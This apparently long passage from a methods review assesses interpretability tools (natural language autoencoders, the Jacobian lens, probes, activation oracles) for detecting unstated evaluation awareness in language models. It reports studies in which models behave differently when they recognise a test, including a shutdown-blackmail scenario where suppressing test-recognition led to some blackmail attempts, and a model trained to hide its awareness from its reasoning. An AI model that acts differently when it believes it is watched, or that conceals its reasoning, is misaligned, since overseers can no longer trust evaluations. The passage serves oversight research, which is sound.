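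Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support their natural language autoencoders by citing agreement with sparse autoencoder features. This evidence is partly independent, because a sparse autoencoder has no prior knowledge of language that could produce a plausible but false account. However, both tools learn to reconstruct activations from the same model, so both will tend to capture whatever accounts for much of the variance, such as the topic of the text. If a language model also names the sparse features, both tools depend on a language model's guesses.

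A few matching cases also leave out the comparison that the second criterion requires. If the verbalizer mentions reward models on the same transcripts where a "reward model" feature is active, the researcher should check whether it mentions them just as often when features for grading, feedback or machine learning are active. If it does, the tools agree only on a broad theme, not on the specific concept.

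### Self-report as a method

Another way to measure a model's state is to ask it, which requires no access to activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared self-ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation to rate its current state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was. They built the probes from responses to neutral questions under contrasting system prompts, such as one telling the model to be happy and one telling it to be sad.

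Each probe's scores come from two places, the response before the question, averaged over its tokens, and the single token at which the model begins its answer. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changed for each standard deviation of the probe score, averaged over the eight models and adjusted for trends over the conversation.

| Concept | Probe before the question | Probe after the question |
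|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The two methods are less independent in the second column, so its stronger associations don't necessarily show better convergent validity. Martorell and Bianchi read the probe at the same token from which the model computes the rating, and they acknowledge that the probe may partly read the rating itself. The first column is the fairer test of whether a rating describes the model's state before anyone asked for it, and the association there is close to zero for three of the four concepts.

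Asking the model about its state also shifted the probe score, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as far. A self-report can therefore disagree with an earlier probe reading even if both are accurate, because the question came between them.

The ratings did poorly on discriminant validity even with the later reading. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own concept in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept, and chance would give about 8 with four probes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. This fails the second criterion, because the larger association is between measures that differ in both concept and method.

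The ratings also show signs of method variance. Ratings for different concepts correlated at 0.23 on average, while the probe scores for those concepts correlated at −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. If the ratings had correlated because the underlying states go together, the probe scores should have correlated too. The model's ratings of its own state were associated nearly as strongly with its ratings of how the user seemed (0.27 to 0.38) as with its ratings of how "the assistant" seemed (0.31 to 0.44). A general impression of the conversation could produce both results.

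Despite these failures, the ratings may still be related to the model's internal state. Steering along a concept's probe direction changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the models apparently use something along these directions when they answer. The probes could also be at fault, although Martorell and Bianchi checked them in two ways. A judge model recognized the effect of steering with an accuracy of 0.63 to 0.97, and in all 32 combinations the probe scored responses higher when the model was instructed to express the concept, though in one the difference was not significant. Each concept had only one question wording, so a different wording might give different results. In larger models, ratings for different concepts were less correlated, but each rating was no more specific to its own concept's probe.

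Behavior gives a third way to measure the same states. Martorell and Bianchi cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that models' reports of their own personality were stable but didn't match how they behaved. They also cite Kocielnik and colleagues (2026), who found that the match depended on whether the report and the behavior came from the same context. This may be because the model's dispositions change with the context, or because the shared context acts as shared method variance and raises the agreement. Measuring several dispositions in both contexts would help tell these explanations apart, because shared method variance should also raise the correlations between different dispositions.

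Martorell and Bianchi's study comes close to a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it has only two methods and no reliabilities in Campbell and Fiske's sense. None of the studies of probes, lenses and verbalizers described in earlier sections includes a full matrix for all three tools, though other researchers may have published one. Those studies therefore don't show whether the three tools would meet the four criteria on the same transcripts.

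### Low agreement is not a calibration difference

Published matrices from related research show how easy it is to misread one. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure 26 psychological traits of the people who wrote 5,001 Reddit posts. One method counted words from emotion and sentiment dictionaries, and the other had GPT-4o extract psychological patterns from the text. GPT-4o then used each method's output to fill in standard questionnaires as if it were the person who wrote the post.

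The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.06 on average (range 0.01 to 0.12). With 5,001 posts, a correlation of 0.06 differs significantly from zero, but the two scores share less than half a percent of their variance. These values fail the first criterion, which requires correlations large enough to justify further work. Harry and colleagues instead attribute the low values to calibration, arguing that the methods measure the same constructs on different scales.

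A difference in calibration cannot explain a low correlation. If one method returned twice the other's score plus one, their scores would differ but correlate perfectly. Even if the relation between the scales were curved, the correlation would be substantial as long as both methods ranked the posts in the same order. A correlation of 0.06 means that they rank the posts almost independently.

Harry and colleagues' main evidence for agreement is the correlation, within each post, between the 26 scores from one method and the 26 from the other, which averaged 0.71. But the formula they give uses the scores before standardization, and the questionnaires have different scales and typical levels. If nearly every post scores about 5 on self-direction, 3 on extraversion and 1 on gambling, any post's scores from one method will correlate strongly with any other post's scores from the second method.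 Correlating each post's scores from one method with a randomly chosen post's scores from the other would show how much of the 0.71 comes from these typical levels.

The paper reports that correlations between different traits across the two methods were about as low as those for the same trait, and concludes that neither method confuses distinct constructs. But low correlations between different traits support discriminant validity only if the correlations for the same trait are higher, since a random number generator would also produce scores that don't correlate with other traits. The low correlations for the same trait are worse given that both methods share a GPT-4o step, because method variance from that step should have raised the agreement.

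The same mistake is possible with readout tools. A probe and a verbalizer might both give high scores for "formal" and low scores for "angry" on nearly every transcript. Their profiles would look alike even if they gave their highest "angry" scores to entirely different transcripts.

Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for a lack of convergence: neither method measures the trait, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The third is plausible for evaluation awareness. A probe might respond to an artificial style of prompt while a verbalizer reports explicit suspicion. A near-zero correlation between them would then be a reason to split the concept in two.

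### Values that change after centering

In the second example, the methods agree well, but the correlations depend heavily on how the researchers prepared the scores. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language model judges decide whether conversations contained enough evidence to assess each of nine symptoms of depression. The judges followed five different protocols. The matrix covers 560 participants, some of them simulated.

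| | Same symptom, different protocol | Different symptom, same protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.738 | 0.309 |
| After subtracting each participant's average | 0.620 | −0.069 |
| Original scores, Chinese conversations | 0.840 | 0.512 |
| Original scores, English conversations | 0.548 | 0.054 |

On average, the third criterion holds in every row, but the correlation between different symptoms ranges from 0.512 to below zero. Some of the correlation probably comes from the conversations themselves. The sources vary widely in length and format, with a median of 276 speaker turns in one Chinese collection and 60 in an English one. A long clinical interview is more likely to cover both sleep and appetite, so the two scores correlate across participants even if the judges distinguish the symptoms perfectly. Subtracting each participant's average removes these general differences.

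Centering also creates negative correlations by arithmetic. Suppose a transcript scores 0.9 for one concept and 0.5 for another. After subtracting the average of 0.7, the scores are 0.2 and −0.2. With two concepts, one centered score is always the negative of the other, so their correlation is −1 whatever the tools measured. With nine unrelated concepts and perfect agreement between methods, the correlation between different concepts would be −1/8, or −0.125. If Xu and colleagues subtracted the mean of all 45 scores for each participant, unrelated symptoms would give about −0.09 at the level of agreement they found. The observed −0.069 is therefore not evidence that the symptoms exclude each other, and Xu and colleagues rightly warn readers to interpret it with the centering in mind. A newer panel of three judges showed the same change, from 0.514 and 0.235 to 0.360 and −0.025.

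Whether to center the scores depends on what the average represents. If long transcripts get higher scores from every tool for every concept, centering removes an irrelevant effect of length. But if models really do deceive more in transcripts where they recognize a test, centering removes part of the relation the researcher wants to study. Reporting results with and without centering, and separately for each source of transcripts, shows how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

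### From four criteria to a model of the scores

The four criteria require many separate comparisons and don't measure how much variance comes from the concept and how much from the tool. Schmitt and Stults describe a simple method, based on analysis of variance, that uses three average correlations from the matrix. The average between different concepts measured by different tools estimates the variance from a general factor that affects every score. Subtracting it from the average for the same concept measured by different tools gives the concept's share, and subtracting it from the average for different concepts measured by the same tool gives the tool's share. The remaining variance combines error with any interaction between concept and tool.

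In the invented matrix, the three averages are 0.20 for different concepts and tools, 0.43 for the same concept, and 0.37 for the same tool. The general factor accounts for about 20% of the variance, the concepts for 22%, the tools for 17% and the remainder for 40%. By this summary, the concepts matter more than the tools. But the probe still failed the third criterion for "being tested", and the averages don't show this because all three tools do well on harmful topics. Schmitt and Stults consider this the most serious practical limitation of the method, since most researchers want to evaluate particular measures.

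Confirmatory factor analysis estimates a separate set of numbers for each measure. In its most direct form, the score for concept c from tool t is

x_ct = λ_ct · C_c + γ_ct · M_t + e_ct.

C_c is an unobserved factor for the concept, and M_t is one for the tool. The loadings λ and γ show how strongly each factor affects this score, and e is the part of the score that neither factor explains. If the score and both factors have a variance of 1 and the two factors are uncorrelated, a probe score with λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.7 gets 36% of its variance from the concept and 49% from the tool. The concept factors may correlate with each other, and so may the tool factors.

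This model often fails in practice. For three concepts and three tools, it has to estimate 18 loadings and 6 correlations between factors from only 36 observed correlations. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the calculation often doesn't converge or gives impossible results such as a negative variance. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model.

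Researchers have tried simpler versions, but each adds an assumption. One requires the method factors to be uncorrelated, which would be wrong for a probe and a steering vector built from the same prompts. Another removes one method factor, and a third replaces the method factors with correlations between the leftover terms of scores from the same method. Marsh and colleagues find no consensus among experts on which version to use. They also object that all the standard versions add the effects of trait and method together, so none can detect that a method works well for one trait and badly for another. Readout tools are likely to have such interactions. For example, a lens that reads single words may do well on harmful topics and badly on deception, which has no typical word.

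### The extended framework

Marsh and colleagues keep the logic of the 1959 criteria but change the calculations. Their framework has three parts.

One approach is to measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, such as several questionnaire items. A factor model with one factor for each combination then estimates the correlations between combinations, corrected for measurement error. This model is easier to estimate because it doesn't separate the effects of trait and method. For a probe, the indicators could be several versions trained on different prompts, so that the correction includes the effect of wording.

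The second part replaces visual comparison with statistical tests. The researcher estimates the difference between a validity value, or an average of several, and the values it should exceed, and calculates the standard error of that difference. Marsh and colleagues list five guidelines, one more than Campbell and Fiske's four criteria. The extra guideline is to check whether the average correlation between traits is similar across methods, because a large difference suggests that some methods contribute more variance than others. In the invented matrix, these averages are 0.45 for the probe, 0.26 for the lens and 0.41 for the verbalizer. Much of the lens's lower value comes from its low reliability, since correcting for unreliability changes the averages to 0.50, 0.41 and 0.54.

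The third part is to treat both dimensions of the matrix alike. In one example, 18,047 students in four countries provided data on five traits, such as self-concept (how good they think they are at a subject) and intrinsic motivation, in five school subjects. The subjects take the place of methods, but they are also interesting in themselves. The same trait correlated at 0.43 on average across subjects, and different traits correlated at 0.39 within a subject. The difference of 0.04 is small, though statistically significant in such a large sample.

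This example also shows that the third criterion involves a tradeoff. Self-concept in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with self-concept in physics and at 0.35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference of 0.16 supports the claim that self-concept is one trait across subjects, but it counts against the claim that attitudes to mathematics form a unit.

Most questions about readout tools concern the concepts more than the tools. A researcher who wants to know whether a model recognizes a test has no separate interest in what all probe scores have in common, and Marsh and colleagues allow for treating methods as a nuisance in such cases. Giving both dimensions equal weight makes more sense when the second dimension is the layer, the type of conversation or the kind of cue that reveals a test. If scores for "being tested" correlate weakly between agent tasks and multiple-choice questions,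 the model may represent the two situations differently.

The framework still needs enough indicators to estimate each factor. Marsh and colleagues had only one for achievement and one for aspirations in each subject, so they could not fully correct those scores for measurement error. A readout study with one probe, one word list and one question for each concept would have this problem with every measure. Statistical tests also become less informative as the data grow. Researchers can easily score 50,000 transcripts, which is enough to make a difference of 0.01 significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance.

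### An error that every tool shares

A matrix can meet all the criteria even if every tool measures the wrong thing. Suppose test prompts usually sound artificial, and the probe, lens and verbalizer all respond to that. Their scores for "being tested" will correlate strongly with each other. If artificial prompts are no more common among deceptive or harmful transcripts than among others, the correlations with the other two concepts will be low. The matrix would not reveal the error because it has no row for artificial prompts.

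Adding "artificial prompt" as a fourth concept would help test whether the tools distinguish it from "being tested". If the probe's score for "being tested" correlated as strongly with the lens's score for "artificial prompt" as with the lens's score for "being tested", the second criterion would fail. Campbell and Fiske caution that discrimination is never complete. A measure of social poise may differ clearly from a measure of aesthetic interests but be indistinguishable from a measure of leadership. A matrix can show only that a tool's scores differ from the other scores included in the matrix.

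A shared error can also affect all the concepts. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, compared with about 12% for the difference between mechanical and electrical content. The general factor could be technical ability or skill at multiple-choice tests, since both kinds of question were multiple-choice. Separating these explanations would require methods that differ more. Probes, lenses and verbalizers have a similar limitation, because they all read activations from the same model on the same transcripts, and those activations all contain information about the text.

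Correlations alone can't distinguish shared errors from shared success. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with five imaginary judges who know the right answer to a yes-or-no question and each independently get 5% of cases wrong. The answers of any two judges correlate at 0.81. If the five judges instead relied on the same misleading cue, with the same rate of independent slips, their answers would also correlate at 0.81.

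This concern also applies to their real judges. The newer panel had a reasonable matrix, but Xu and colleagues then edited conversations in ways that should have led to a known answer, for example by having the patient take back an earlier statement. People gave the intended answer 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the type of edit, while individual judges did so only 4% to 28% of the time. Some of the early failures came from formatting and technical errors, but accuracy stayed low after the researchers fixed those. The judges did much better on 120 unedited cases, where their combined answers matched the human consensus 76.5% of the time. The edits revealed a weakness that the correlations had not, because each edit supplied a right answer that didn't come from any of the judges.

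## A full check of one reading: whether a model believes it is being tested

Xu and colleagues could expose their judges' weakness because they knew the right answer for each edited conversation. Researchers have no such answer for evaluation awareness when a model doesn't mention being tested. They have still tried to read it with verbalizers, lenses and probes, and their studies cover most of the checks described so far.

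Developers use safety tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. If the model recognizes a test and behaves better because of it, the prediction fails. Developers usually look for this recognition in the model's written reasoning, but that can mislead them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than the older Opus 4.5 (45.5% versus 12.5%) but mentioned being evaluated without prompting less often (2.3% versus 11.0%), so anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

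Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking the model afterwards can mislead, because a model rereading the whole transcript can combine clues it had not combined while answering, and a deceptive model could lie. They therefore looked in the activations for awareness of being tested.

### Fifty descriptions for each transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder (NLA) to Claude Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. One evaluation tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

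To turn such descriptions into a rate, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader model judge the description of each one. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the grader flagged at least one of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

The control was a set of real coding sessions from inside Anthropic. The grader flagged 2 of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The reading was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% on real claude.ai conversations.

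The 5% line is uncertain because it is based on only 50 control transcripts. The true rate in coding sessions could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 7% on an evaluation is little evidence of a difference. The 26% rate is clearly above that range.

Marking a transcript when even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged also makes the rate hard to interpret. If 1% of a response's tokens yield a flagged description, the chance of at least one among 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The low rate on real conversations therefore shows that the grader seldom flags descriptions wrongly there. But the rule conflicts with the researchers' advice to trust a claim more when it recurs at several tokens. Reporting how many of the 50 descriptions were flagged would show whether a typical marked transcript had one flagged description or twenty.

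The grader also applied a broad definition of awareness. It counted "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" as aware, but not a description that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam. A model can recognize the style of a benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it, so some of the 26% on SWE-bench could be recognition of this kind.

The study doesn't report a text-only baseline for this reading. The verbalizer could add the name SWE-bench from its own knowledge even if the activation represents only a bug report about a well-known library. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer makes fewer such inferences when it receives one activation instead of the whole text. To estimate how much this matters, the same grader could be used to count how often descriptions written from the text alone mention a test.

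### Comparing groups that should differ

Without a right answer for any single transcript, researchers can still compare groups of transcripts that ought to differ. Psychologists call this known-groups testing. For example, a depression questionnaire should give higher scores to patients in treatment for depression than to other people, even if nobody knows exactly how severe any one case is.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three such comparisons. They compared evaluations with real use, steered the model toward or away from the idea of a test, and had Claude rewrite evaluation prompts to look more realistic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats all three on Opus 4.6 with the Jacobian lens. The score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe"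 and "guitar".

| Comparison | NLA | Jacobian lens | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 4% on coding sessions | Higher than coding sessions on 12 of 16, higher than claude.ai conversations on 10 | Topic, format, length |
| Steering toward and away from a test | Changed as expected on all six evaluations | Changed as expected on all six | The added vector is in the activations that the tools read |
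| Original and more realistic prompts | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise | Lower on all 11, significantly on eight | Tone, layout, answer options |

These results show that the tool doesn't produce talk of testing at random, but they don't show what it responds to, because the groups differ in more than the model's likely beliefs. One original prompt in the realism comparison was a chemistry question with four lettered options. The rewrite began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound" and listed the options in a sentence. A tool that responded only to lettered options or an exam-like tone would also have given a lower reading after the rewrite.

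The design makes two other explanations less likely. The real traffic included conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to bypass safeguards, and the NLA's readings were low on those too, so a harmful topic alone doesn't explain the high readings. Steering kept the prompt fixed, which rules out its format as the cause. But the steering vector was the difference between activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched control. The researchers added it at every layer, so the tools read activations that contained it. Their response shows that they can detect this state when someone adds it, but not that the model enters it by itself.

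Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unstated awareness, but they claim only that the reading rises and falls with the model's belief. A reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the readings to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate belief in absolute terms.

### Test format without a test

A crossed design can separate the format of a prompt from its purpose. Devbunova (2026) applied one to linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from users' requests, which differ in both format and purpose. Devbunova added two crossed groups: users' requests that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems, and opening lines from a dataset that tests understanding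 of dialogue. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual two groups and another on all four. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from the dialogue test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' requests as written | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

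The usual probe has nearly perfect accuracy on the groups it learned from, but on the crossed groups it is right 0% and 5.5% of the time. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two original groups. Formal style doesn't explain it either, because rewriting the requests in academic prose left the probe's accuracy on them at about 0%. The results were similar at every layer tested from 8 to 31.

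The experiment shows that format alone can determine the score. It doesn't show that the probe measures the model's belief incorrectly, because the labels record where a prompt came from, not whether the model believed it was being tested. The opening line of an everyday dialogue gives the model no reason to suspect a test. A user's request with four lettered options looks like a test, and the model may well believe it is one. If so, the usual probe would measure the model's belief correctly even though its scores disagree with the labels.

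The success of the other probe is also doubtful. Each crossed group came from a single source, so this probe could have learned to recognize one dialogue dataset and one model's rewriting style. Its results on safety benchmarks support that suspicion, since neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although both benchmarks consist of test prompts. Training the probe without one source and then testing it on that source would show whether it had learned anything more general.

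Noël found that scores depended on wording, with the model accounting for 0.8% of the variance in its own score. A better choice of prompts would not remove that dependence. Neither the NLA study nor the lens study reports a comparable figure for its readings, and neither includes a crossed comparison, in which a prompt's format suggests one thing and its stated purpose another. For example, one could add to a benchmark question that the user is a student revising for an exam, or announce a test in a casual chat, and see whether the reading follows the format or the stated purpose.

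### Removing the words for a test

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses what the Jacobian lens reads. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six versions of the blackmail scenario and collected words such as "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation" that ranked near the top of the lens's lists. They then removed the directions for these words from the activations at every token, in the middle and later layers where the lens gives readable results, and ran each version 30 times.

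In 71% of ordinary runs and 3% of altered runs, the model's reasoning included a statement that the scenario was a test. The model attempted blackmail in none of the 180 ordinary runs and 13 of the 180 altered runs.

The method itself partly explains the drop in stated awareness, because a lens direction is defined as one that disposes the model to say a particular word. The change in blackmail is more informative, since none of the removed words refers to blackmail. It suggests that recognizing the scenario as artificial had helped prevent blackmail, though it was not the only restraint, since in most of the altered runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons. Removing the same number of unrelated but equally active words would help test whether any comparable damage to the model produces some blackmail.

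The construct may also be misnamed. Many of the removed words, such as "sham", "mock" and "dummy", describe something fabricated, not specifically a test. Gurnee and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature with similar lens words, including "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". It is active on April Fools' science papers as well as on the blackmail prompt, and suppressing it reduced statements that the scenario was a test from 28 of 50 runs to 10. A reader can recognize a hoax paper without feeling tested. Awareness of fabricated content and awareness of a test would also differ in an openly announced exam with genuine questions, or when a real user wants help with a novel. Gurnee and colleagues note that "fictional" may rise whenever someone discusses fiction.

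Studies also differ on how much awareness matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open models and found that this had at most small effects on the models' answers.

### Agreement with other tools and with the model's words

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with the NLA at about 94,000 positions, each at the start of one of Opus 4.6's turns in an audit transcript. The NLA method had flagged 198 of them. On these 198 and 594 unflagged positions, the lens score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.853. This is fairly good convergent evidence, because the researchers fitted the lens on ordinary text, not on the NLA's descriptions.

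The comparison provides less evidence of discriminant validity, because the control words were mostly everyday objects. Scores for words such as "danger" or "secret" might separate the flagged and unflagged positions almost as well. The agreement is also too weak to identify individual cases. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a cutoff with a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 86 of the 198 flagged positions, along with roughly 4,700 unflagged ones.

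On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA's descriptions expressed awareness less often than Opus 4.6 openly said it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that a sample of 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. But they also found that descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't express awareness, which sampling cannot explain. A low reading from this tool is therefore weak evidence that the model is unaware.

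In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probe scores with stated awareness of being tested in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as coming from a real user and once as coming from an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the direction separated an honesty benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. For 1,000 prompts from that benchmark, they had GPT-5.4 rate how far each response expressed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between probe score and rating was below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

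These correlations look smaller than they are because stated awareness was so rare. If a share p of responses expresses awareness and the rating is simply yes or no, then

rank correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p)).

In Qwen3-32B, p was about 5.3%, so even a perfect probe could reach only 0.39. The probe reached 0.188, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. The best random direction that Heidari and colleagues tried in this model reached 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67. In four of the six models, the probe did no better than the best random direction, although the best of ten random directions is a demanding standard.

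Steering along the same direction worked much better than reading it. Steering raised the average rating (on a 0-to-3 scale) by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effects were irregular, and many settings produced empty responses.

Low agreement between the probe and the model's statements could mean that the probe is poor, but it could also mean that the model is often aware of being tested and doesn't say so. A probe that matched the statements perfectly would add nothing to reading them. To distinguish a poor probe from unstated awareness, researchers need a model whose unstated awareness they can observe.

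### A model that marks what it recognizes

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues built such a model for *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training discouraged the model from discussing the evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. Whether the symbol appears then serves as the correct label for each prompt.

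How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the model is told about being evaluated. On harmful requests from HarmBench, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default and in 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation. When the prompt stated that there was no evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations with ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and an activation oracle. They built every tool on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. All the tools did best just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives AUROCs at that point for Anthropic's lens score and for the best version of each tool. Big-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning problems, and EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain harmful requests with added hints that the model is being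 tested.

| Prompts | Lens, Anthropic's score | Lens, extended word list | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |
| Median without Big-Bench Hard | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.527 | 0.562 |

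The last row is the fairer summary because prompts in Big-Bench Hard began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A tool could therefore succeed there without detecting awareness. Even the remaining figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best versions and the best position after seeing the results. With the oracle's special training switched off, the best of the same 18 ways of asking still had a median of 0.580, so the training added little.

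The symbol is a good label only for awareness that a question looks like a test. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 0.2% of prompts from a set of simulated company scenarios that includes blackmail. Announcing an evaluation raised the second figure only to 0.4%. Across prompts, the symbol was associated with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test (0.42), but not with the model's suspicions about the user's intentions (−0.09). The tools' failure is therefore weak evidence about the suspicion described in the NLA's output for the blackmail scenario. The failure is still serious, because a question that looks like a test should be an easy case.

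In this model, steering along a direction can also work when reading from it doesn't. One direction, taken from the same earlier study as Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs, predicted the symbol at about chance, with a median AUROC of 0.485. But steering along it toward evaluation raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%.

*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Montoya, Haskins and Adams) reports better results for probes. The models in the study had learned to use a Python notation called type hints more often in contexts that resemble evaluations. The researchers resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detected mention of evaluation. Probes trained on other kinds of task still had AUROCs of 0.81 in a Nemotron model and 0.71 in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. The results were probably better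 because the probes' labels distinguished evaluation contexts from deployment contexts, which may differ in visible ways, whereas Donnelly and colleagues' tools had to predict the model's reaction to each prompt.

### Results for each tool

In the table, "not run" means that none of the studies above reports the check.

| Check | Tool and model | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control for what the tool adds | NLA, Opus 4.6 | No text-only baseline or exchanged activations for this reading | Not run |
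| | Jacobian lens, Opus 4.6 | Subtracts unrelated words; no related words or random model | Passed for unrelated words; rest not run |
| | Difference of means, Qwen2.5 | Content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of published scores | Mostly failed |
| Reliability across wordings | Difference of means, Qwen2.5 | Coefficient of 0.018 for one framing pair | Failed |
| | NLA and lens, Opus 4.6 | None | Not run |
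| Known groups | NLA and lens, Opus 4.6 | Expected changes in three comparisons | Passed |
| | Difference of means, six open models | AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer | Passed |
| Format crossed with purpose | Usual probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5% of reformatted requests classified as evaluation | Failed |
| | Probe trained on all four groups, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2% of reformatted requests, but none of 920 safety prompts | Passed on familiar sources, failed on new ones |
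| | NLA and lens, Opus 4.6 | None | Not run |
| Use by the model | Lens words, Sonnet 4.5 | Blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs after removal | Passed, without a matched control |
| | Difference of means, four open models | Steering raised stated awareness clearly in three | Passed in three |
| | NLA, Opus 4.6 | No steering with edited claims about testing | Not run |
| Agreement | NLA with lens, Opus 4.6 | AUROC of 0.853 | Passed, without related concepts |
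| | NLA with stated awareness, Opus 4.6 | Lower reading than stated rate on blackmail | Failed |
| | Difference of means with stated awareness, six open models | Correlations below 0.19, close to random directions | Failed |
| Known answer | Lens, Qwen3.5-27B | Medians of 0.531 and 0.717 | Failed |
| | Probes, Qwen3.5-27B | Best median of 0.661 | Failed |
| | Activation oracle, Qwen3.5-27B | Best median of 0.632 | Failed |
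| | Probes, Nemotron and Qwen3.5 coding models | AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71 for evaluation contexts | Passed on an easier label |
| | NLA | None | Not run |

The NLA's readings can help a developer choose between versions of an evaluation. If a rewrite lowers the reading, the new version probably looks less like a test. The readings don't yet support the claim that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested on 26% of SWE-bench problems. The most useful further checks of that claim would be a text-only baseline and a comparison that varies format and purpose independently.

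The Jacobian lens has the best evidence that a model uses what the tool reads, although that evidence comes from one scenario and one model. "Recognizes artificial content" describes the reading more accurately than "believes it is being tested". A researcher should not use the lens on a new model to decide whether that model recognized a particular prompt as a test.

Difference-of-means directions work better for changing a model's apparent awareness than for measuring it. Their scores depend too much on wording to be used for ranking models. A trained probe could still be useful for a fixed kind of prompt, but only after it passes a crossed test on sources outside its training data.

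The evidence is weakest for the activation oracle. It failed the only check that any of these studies ran on it, and it did little better than the same model without the oracle's training.
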